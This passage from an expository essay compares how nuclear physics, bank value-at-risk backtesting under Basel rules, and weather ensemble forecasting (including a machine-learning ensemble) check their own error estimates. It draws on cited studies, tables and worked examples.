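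In 2017 Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl used this idea to calculate how probable different scales were, with more energies and more kinds of measurement than the 2015 study. Their results agreed with the assumed scale for versions of the theory whose series behaved regularly, but some versions don't. Physicists have to blur the forces at very short distances to do the calculations, and in 2015 Furnstahl and colleagues found that heavier blurring disrupts the pattern. In one of the more heavily blurred versions, with an assumed scale of 400 MeV, the rule of thumb allowed a correction of about 5 millibarns, but the next correction was 6.8.

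Errors at nearby energies also tend to be similar. If a calculation is too high at 100 MeV, it will almost certainly be too high at 101 MeV, so a hundred closely spaced successes may be worth only a few independent ones. In 2019 Melendez, Furnstahl and colleagues therefore treated each coefficient c as a smooth curve that varies with energy. Their method estimates how large the curves usually are and how quickly they change, then tests whether a new curve as a whole looks like the earlier ones. This makes physicists less likely to count the same success many times.

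### An error bar for the sun

Barlucchi, Gnech and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory*, applied the 2019 method to the fusion of two protons, the first step in the process that produces most of the sun's energy. At the energies inside the sun, this fusion happens too rarely to measure in a laboratory, so astronomers have to rely on a calculated rate and its calculated error.

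The calculation did well on the most basic check. Each new correction narrowed the error band, and each band was compatible with the one before. The new curves for the forces between the particles were also similar enough to the earlier ones to pass the statistical tests.

Other checks went less well. The error bands were too wide, because the changes between calculations were much smaller than the bands allowed. In the part of the calculation that describes how the protons turn into a deuteron, one of the two curves tested was outside its 95% range, apparently because it matched the prediction too closely. Bands that are too wide are safer than bands that are too narrow, but they still mean that the error model overestimates the errors.

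The breakdown scale was also uncertain. Barlucchi and colleagues tried seven versions of the nuclear forces, and the best-fitting scale ranged from 450 to 800 MeV. They used an average of 550 MeV. Across that range, a term proportional to Q⁴ changes by a factor of 10.

The seven versions belong to two families, and the difference between them shows what this kind of error model leaves out. The results below are in the units physicists use for the fusion rate.

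| Versions of the forces | Calculated rate | Estimated error from omitted terms |
|---|---|---|
| First family (three versions) | 4.088 to 4.090 | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Second family (four versions) | 4.029 to 4.063 | 0.010 to 0.014 |

Using only the first family would have given an error of about 0.004, although a respectable alternative gives an answer up to 0.06 lower. The omitted terms were probably as small as the theory implied, but the choice of family mattered more. Barlucchi and colleagues therefore added the spread between versions to their error, and report 4.068 ± 0.025, an uncertainty of 0.6%. They also mention correcting a bug in their computer code, which had hardly affected earlier results but which no series in powers of Q could have revealed.

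### Is a theory believable within its limits?

Scientists have given up many successful theories, which makes some philosophers doubt that today's are true. Porter Williams replied in *Scientific Realism Made Effective* (2019) that physicists should believe the parts of an effective theory that would stay the same whatever the unknown physics beyond its limit turned out to be, and keep an open mind about the rest. This position is often called *effective realism*. Physicists can calculate which parts would stay the same and which depend on the unknown physics.

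Fermi's theory shows how this might work. The W boson has a mass of 80 GeV, so at 0.1 GeV it changes the theory's results by roughly (0.1/80)², or about two parts in a million. The discovery of the W boson left the theory's account of the force's strength and the pattern of decays it produces almost unchanged, and an effective realist in 1950 would have been right to believe that account.

Effective realists have to drop the core claim of Fermi's theory, that four particles meet at a point, and critics ask how much is then left to believe beyond the accuracy of the predictions. Effective realists can still believe that a force of this strength turns neutrons into protons, which is a true claim about the world. But that is much less than the theory originally claimed, and physicists in 1950 would have needed to know which part to drop.

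The philosopher Laura Ruetsche has raised a more serious objection. The calculations show that a theory's results would survive many changes to the physics beyond its limit, but only changes that physicists can describe within the same general framework. A successor built on a quite different framework might change more of those results. Effective realists can reply that the successor must still reproduce the old theory's successes, although this defends the theory's predictions better than it defends their beliefs about what the theory describes.

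The predicted limit may also be in the wrong place, or not exist. Some physicists think the infinities in quantum versions of general relativity come from the method of approximation, and that the full theory would remain finite at every energy. Crowther and De Haro point out that this would remove one of the main reasons for treating general relativity as merely an effective theory. Other critics, including the philosopher Doreen Fraser, want to interpret an exact theory rather than an approximation with a cut-off, although nobody has yet constructed an exact theory that describes real-world forces.

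Trust in a theory within its stated limits is best supported when people have tested its error model as well as its predictions. Nuclear physicists have at least begun to do this. For general relativity, a correction of one part in 10⁷⁶ is too small to detect, so looking for it can't test the error model.

General relativity could also be failing where its error model predicts almost no error. Stars and galaxies don't move as the theory predicts from the matter astronomers can see. Space is far less curved in a galaxy than at the edge of a black hole with the mass of the sun, so the extra terms should be even smaller there. Most physicists conclude that there is unseen matter. If the theory of gravity is wrong instead, it is failing well within the range where the error model implies it is accurate. Le Verrier had to choose between the same two explanations for the orbits of Uranus and Mercury,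 and unseen matter turned out to be right only for Uranus.

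## Banks and weather services that forecast their own errors

Unlike physicists who study gravity, banks and weather services predict errors large enough to cause financial losses or deaths, and they usually find out within days what happened. As a result, they have long records of how well they predict their own failures.

### One bad day in a hundred

Since the early 1990s, large banks have summarized their trading risk with a figure called *value at risk*, or VaR, which they recalculate daily. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only 1% of days. A day when the loss exceeds that day's VaR is a *breach*, and the bank should have about 2.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days.

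After a breach, the bank can fairly point out that it predicted some. Whether the breach supports its model depends on which rival view the model is compared with. If a critic thinks breaches happen on 5% of days, the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which counts against the bank. If the critic thinks the bank is too cautious and breaches happen on only 0.1% of days, the ratio is 0.01/0.001, or 10, which counts in the bank's favour. One day can't settle either dispute, so supervisors count breaches over a year.

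The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each count for an accurate model and for several inaccurate ones. *Coverage*, the share of days on which the loss stays within the VaR figure, is 99% for an accurate model.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Probability at 99% coverage | At 98% | At 97% | Capital multiplier |
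|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 8.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.50 |
| 1 | Green | 20.5% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 1.50 |
| 2 | Green | 25.7% | 8.3% | 1.5% | 1.50 |
| 3 | Green | 21.5% | 14.0% | 3.8% | 1.50 |
| 4 | Green | 13.4% | 17.7% | 7.2% | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.9% | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 2.7% | 14.8% | 13.8% | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.0% | 10.5% | 14.9% | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 0.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 1.88 |
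| 9 | Amber | 0.1% | 3.6% | 11.6% | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 2.00 |

An accurate model has a 6.7% chance of producing exactly five breaches, and a model whose true coverage is 98% has a 17.7% chance, so five breaches favour the worse model by only about 2.6 to 1. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more breaches, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still pass 12.8% of those with 97% coverage. A cut-off of seven would pass nearly all accurate models, but also 37.5% of those with 97% coverage. No single cut-off avoids both mistakes, so the committee uses three zones. In the amber zone, supervisors ask the bank for more information and raise its capital requirement. In the red zone, they raise it automatically and may stop the bank from using the model.

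The multiplier scales up the capital a bank must hold against the risk its model estimates. Five breaches raise it from 1.50 to 1.70, an increase of 13%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the VaR would need to rise by about the same percentage to cut the breach rate from 2% to 1%. So the surcharge roughly corrects the model's estimate, much as a town might read an overconfident engineer's "80%" as "60%". The committee warns that the increase should be larger if extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies.

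A bank with no breaches stays in the green zone, but too few breaches also mean the forecast is wrong. One year without any is weak evidence of this, since an accurate model has an 8.1% chance of producing one. The chance of five such years in a row is about 1 in 290,000. A bank with that record is overstating its risk, so it probably holds more capital than it needs. Its model may also react badly to a crisis, because a wide safety margin hides that fault while markets stay calm.

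### The right number of breaches at the wrong time

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, examined the daily VaR figures and trading revenues of five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Nearly all the breaches came after June 2007, when the crisis began. A supervisor who looked only at the breach rate for the whole period would have missed this and approved of most of the banks, because the rate was not significantly different from 1% at four of the five.

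O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated what VaR figures a simple statistical method called GARCH would have produced from each bank's past revenues. They started these calculations two years into each bank's records, which left too little data to include the fifth bank before the crisis. Its 0% in the table comes from its full record, which began in 2005.

| Bank | Bank's breach rate before the crisis | GARCH before the crisis | Bank's breach rate in the crisis | GARCH in the crisis |
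|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0% | – | 2.7% | 3.1% |

Before the crisis, the banks' average VaR was roughly twice what their results justified, and more than three times at one bank. This was partly because the daily revenues included fees, commissions and interest, which are usually positive, while VaR covered only changes in the value of the banks' holdings. (Basel rules that took effect in 2013 exclude this income from the test.) During the crisis, the same banks had breaches at a rate of 7 to 25 a year. On the current Basel scale, that would put two of them in the amber zone and three in the red.

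An average can hide this. Suppose a bank has one breach in five calm years and 14 in the following year of crisis. Its total is 15 breaches in 1,500 trading days, or exactly 1%. But if the chance of a breach were 1% every day, the chance of so few in the calm years would be about 1 in 21,000, and the chance of so many in the crisis year would be about 1 in 3 million.

Statisticians can detect such clusters without knowing when a crisis began. They check whether breaches are more common in the days after an earlier breach, as the council could with the river model's misses, or whether the gaps between breaches look random. Over the whole period, all five banks clearly failed the tests for clustering.

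The banks' method explains much of the delay. Three of the five used *historical simulation*, which applies past market movements to the bank's current holdings and finds the loss that only 1% of those days would have exceeded. The five banks used about three years of history on average. With 750 days of history, VaR is roughly the eighth-worst loss, so one terrible new day raises it only to what used to be the seventh-worst, and in the crisis the banks' figures took months to adjust.

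GARCH reacts overnight. It measures how much revenues vary by their variance, the square of their standard deviation, and estimates the next day's variance like this:

next variance = a + b × today's variance + c × (today's surprise)²

Suppose a is 0.05, b is 0.85 and c is 0.10, and a bank's revenues normally have a standard deviation of $1 million. An unexpected loss of $4 million raises the variance from 1 to 0.05 + 0.85 + 1.6 = 2.5. The standard deviation becomes $1.58 million, so the next day's VaR rises by about 58%.

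In the crisis, GARCH's breach rates were still two to three times too high, but its breaches clustered little, and its rate was lower than that of the bank's own model at four of the five banks. That reflects poorly on the banks' models, since GARCH used only the banks' past revenues. It was like the clerk who knows only how often the river model fails, if that clerk also tracked whether the failures had been getting worse.

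The banks' VaR figures were too low, but they did contain some useful information. At the three banks that coped better with the crisis, the correlations between VaR and the size of the next day's gain or loss were 0.13, 0.16 and 0.39, compared with 0.17, 0.08 and 0.30 for GARCH. At two of these three banks, then, the bank's model was better than GARCH at separating turbulent days from quiet ones. GARCH tended to overreact to a single large loss. At the other two banks, neither method had any significant ability to separate turbulent days from quiet ones.

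Even an accurate VaR doesn't measure how large a breach will be. Bank 2's worst loss exceeded that day's VaR by about 38 times the bank's average VaR during the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen also estimated the average loss on breach days, but their estimates were much too low in the crisis. Methods that allowed for more extreme losses improved the breach rates only moderately, and one that allowed for sudden jumps had frequent, large breaches because it adapted too slowly.

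Banks and their supervisors had some warning from Berkowitz and O'Brien's *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001), the first detailed study of value-at-risk (VaR) models in use. As O'Brien and Szerszen summarise it, six large American banks overstated their risk between 1998 and 2000, but their breaches clustered in the turmoil after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. A simple GARCH model did at least as well as the banks' own models. Later studies of Canadian, European and American banks between 1999 and early 2007 also found VaR figures that were too high. None of those later samples included a crisis as severe as the one that followed, so readers could easily have concluded that the main problem was too much caution.

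### A forecast of forecast skill

A weather service needs to warn people how reliable each forecast is, for example that tomorrow's is less reliable than today's. *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts* (Roulston, 2005) traces the practice to the 1920s, when Anders Ångström used past errors to put probabilities on frost. In the 1960s, Edward Lorenz and others recognised that the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather can grow into large errors in the forecast. They also found that errors grow much faster in some weather patterns than in others. In 1987, Tennekes and colleagues demanded that forecasters allow for this, in a line Roulston calls a mantra of the profession: "No forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill!"

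Weather forecasters now predict their own errors mainly with *ensembles*. They run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and often vary the model too. The average of the runs is usually the main forecast, and their *spread*, or standard deviation, is a forecast of that average's error. The more the runs disagree, the larger the error forecasters expect.

Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, explain that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between its spread and the size of each day's error. The spread predicts how wide the range of likely errors is, and the actual error is a single draw from that range, so the error can be small even when the spread is wide, or unusually large when the spread is narrow.

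Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on half of all days and 2 degrees on the other half, and a perfect ensemble always predicts which kind of day is coming. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between the ensemble's spread and the size of the error is 0.39. In a random pair with one day of each kind, the day with the smaller standard deviation has the larger error about 30% of the time. If the two standard deviations are 1 and 1.2 degrees, the correlation drops to 0.12, although the ensemble is still perfect. For normally distributed errors, the correlation can't exceed about 0.8, however much the spread varies.

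Whitaker and Loughe concluded that the correlation should be higher where the spread varies a lot from day to day, and they found this pattern in the American weather service's ensembles. They also concluded that the spread is most useful when it is unusually large or small.

Roulston measured the correlation between ensemble spread and forecast error in a year of European forecasts for North America. For four-day forecasts of the height of a pressure level in the middle of the atmosphere, the correlation was 0.43, using the error of a single standard run instead of the error of the ensemble average. The average error over the previous 30 days takes much less computation, and its correlation with forecast error was 0.27. When Roulston sorted the forecasts by spread and averaged them in groups of 1,000, the average error rose steadily with the spread. A correlation of 0.43 is therefore compatible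 with a good error model, and the comparison with recent errors shows that the ensemble added information.

### Why matching spread to error isn't enough

Because individual days prove so little, weather centres often check whether spread and error match on average. Over many forecasts from a reliable ensemble, the average squared error should equal the average squared spread, apart from a small correction for the number of runs. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, prove that an ensemble can pass this test and still be unreliable. For a given place, they show that:

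average squared spread − average squared error = V − 2C − M²

M is how much too warm or too cold the runs are on average. V is how much the variance of each run, over the whole season, exceeds the variance of the real weather. C is the covariance between two runs minus the covariance between a run and the real weather, where covariance measures how much two things vary together. In a reliable ensemble M, V and C are all zero, so the difference is zero. But the difference is also zero if, for example, M is 0, V is 3 and C is 1.5.

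Dirkson and Buehner built an artificial ensemble with those values. It is like forecasting a temperature that has a standard deviation of 1 degree, using runs that vary twice as much. The average squared spread and the average squared error are both about 0.7, so the ensemble looks perfect. But its spread stays at 0.84 degrees while its error changes. When the ensemble average is 3 degrees above normal, the real temperature is only about 1.6 degrees above normal, an error of about 1.4 degrees. When the ensemble average is close to normal, the typical error is about 0.15 degrees.

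The banks had the same problem. Their figures overstated risk in ordinary times and understated it in extreme ones, and over a long enough period the two errors nearly cancelled out.

Another popular check also missed the fault. Forecasters rank the runs from coldest to warmest and count how often the real temperature falls into each gap between them. In a reliable ensemble, the real temperature should fall into every gap equally often, and in this artificial ensemble it did. Calibration plots did show the fault, especially for extreme temperatures.

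Dirkson and Buehner also found the pattern in Canada's operational ensemble, in forecasts made five days ahead over one summer. In much of the southeastern United States, the ensemble's spread matched its error to within statistical uncertainty, although the forecast temperatures varied too much. Even after Dirkson and Buehner corrected its average warm bias, the ensemble overestimated the probability of temperatures in the warmest 5%.

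The mismatch can also lead forecasters to choose the wrong repair. In another artificial example from Dirkson and Buehner, the runs again vary twice as much as the real weather, but the squared spread is 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0. Most forecasters would conclude that the ensemble is overconfident and add random noise to the runs, but the better repair is to halve each run's distance from normal.

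| Treatment | Squared spread | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Add random noise to each run | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Halve each run's distance from normal | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both repairs make the spread match the error, but only one makes the forecasts more accurate, cutting the squared error by 90%. A forecaster who checked only whether spread matched error could not tell which repair was better. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking separately whether the runs have the right average, the right variance, and the right correlation with the real weather.

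### Small ensembles look worse than they are

An opposite mistake is to reject a reliable ensemble because it has few runs. Forecasters often plot squared error against squared spread, and expect a line with a slope of 1. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, show that a small ensemble will produce a flatter line even if it is perfectly reliable. Its spread is only an estimate from a few runs. The days with the largest spreads include many where the runs happened to disagree more than they should have, so the errors on those days are smaller than the spread suggests. The reverse happens on the days with the smallest spreads. For a reliable ensemble, the expected slope is:

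slope = real variation in squared spread ÷ (real variation + sampling noise)

Both quantities on the right are variances. In one of Spaeth and Roberts's artificial set-ups, the formula gives a perfect ensemble a slope of about 0.24 with 11 runs, 0.61 with 51 and 0.89 with 250.

Spaeth and Roberts provide a way to calculate how much flattening to expect from a small number of runs. The calculation uses only the runs, not the actual weather, so forecasters can't adjust it to fit the errors they see and then blame any bad result on having too few runs. Spaeth and Roberts tested it on the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' temperature forecasts for four weeks ahead, using ten runs for each forecast. The slope differed significantly from the expected value over only about 15% of the map. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some real faults probably remain, but most of the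 flattening came from the small number of runs.

The calculation was even more accurate for forecasts of whether the temperature would fall in the middle third of its usual range. Their calibration plot had a slope of 0.128, the same as the slope expected from a reliable ten-run ensemble, although a slope that low looks very poor.

This is a better defense of the model than of the probabilities people receive. With ten runs, most forecasts for that middle range were between 10% and 60%, but the corresponding frequencies ranged only from 27% to 34%. In a smaller test with 100 runs, most forecasts were between 19% and 41%, and the frequencies ranged from 23% to 36%. The larger ensemble's probabilities were less extreme but more informative. Spaeth and Roberts also acknowledge that small ensembles can make real faults harder to detect, so agreement with the expected slope is weaker evidence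 of reliability with only ten runs.

### Ensembles from machine learning

Machine-learning models can produce large ensembles with little computation. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1980, which uses random noise to make its runs differ. It produces one 15-day run in about a minute on a single graphics processor. The European Centre's conventional model takes about an hour on 96 ordinary processors.

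Bonev and colleagues trained the model with a proper scoring rule that compares all the runs with what happened, so it learned to produce a realistic spread as well as an accurate average. That rule scores each place and variable separately, so an ensemble can do well on it even if its runs combine the values into physically impossible weather. They therefore added a second score that compares weather patterns at every scale from local to global.

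They tested ensembles of 50 runs on the weather of 2020, which was not in the training data. The ratio of spread to error approached the ideal of 1. The spread was slightly too large for the first 24 hours, then too small, and the ranking check levelled out at longer range. The model was also more accurate than the European Centre's conventional ensemble. These are good results, especially for a model trained with only 16 runs at a time. But Dirkson and Buehner showed that an ensemble can pass both reliability checks while misjudging extremes, so the model's warnings about heatwaves and storms need separate tests.

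### Who checks, and what a bad result costs

Banks test their own models, but supervisors set the rules and decide the consequences. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares each day's result with its value at risk (VaR), and a loss larger than the VaR counts as a breach. Supervisors assess the number of breaches over the past 12 months, and the bank must explain each one in writing. A day with a missing result or VaR figure also counts as a breach, so a bank can't lower its count by leaving out a bad number. The bank counts breaches once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if its holdings hadn't changed during the day, and supervisors use the larger count.

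The rules allow one excuse. A bank may ask to exclude a breach caused by a risk it isn't allowed to model, but only if the capital it already has to hold against that risk exceeds its loss that day. The bank must provide evidence, and the supervisor can refuse. This excuse is stricter than the ones Popper complained about, because the bank has to hold the capital before anything goes wrong.

A bank in the red zone has a capital multiplier a third higher than one in the green zone, and it may lose the right to use its model. A trading desk loses that right after more than 12 breaches in a year, and must then calculate its capital with a standard formula. Overstating risk also costs money, since a bank that doubles its model's estimates has to hold roughly twice the capital. So a bank has some incentive to be accurate in both directions, although only breaches trigger an investigation.

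Scientists at weather services do much of the checking themselves. Dirkson and Buehner work for the Canadian government's weather service, and Spaeth and Roberts for the European Centre. A bad result usually leads to more research or a change to the model rather than a fine, and the people who relied on the forecast suffer most of the harm. The checking depends heavily on the scientists' willingness to publish unwelcome results, as Dirkson and Buehner did about their own service's ensemble.

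Neither field has a completely independent measure of what happened. Banks use their own pricing models to calculate their daily gains and losses. Weather services often compare forecasts with their own reconstruction of the weather, which combines observations with a forecasting model. Dirkson and Buehner reduced this problem by testing five-day forecasts, whose errors should be much larger than those in the reconstruction.

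Weather services have far more data than banks. Roulston's single year of forecasts covered 2,911 places on more than 300 days at each forecast range. That gives over 900,000 comparisons per range, though neighbouring places have similar weather. A weather service can also check its error forecasts against many storms and heatwaves every year. A bank gets only 250 results a year, and crises can be years apart. Nine years passed between the Russian default and the start of the financial crisis, so a bank may not find out how its model behaves in a crisis until it is in one. For this reason, O'Brien and Szerszen suggest that banks supplement VaR with stress exercises, which estimate what they would lose in an imagined crisis.
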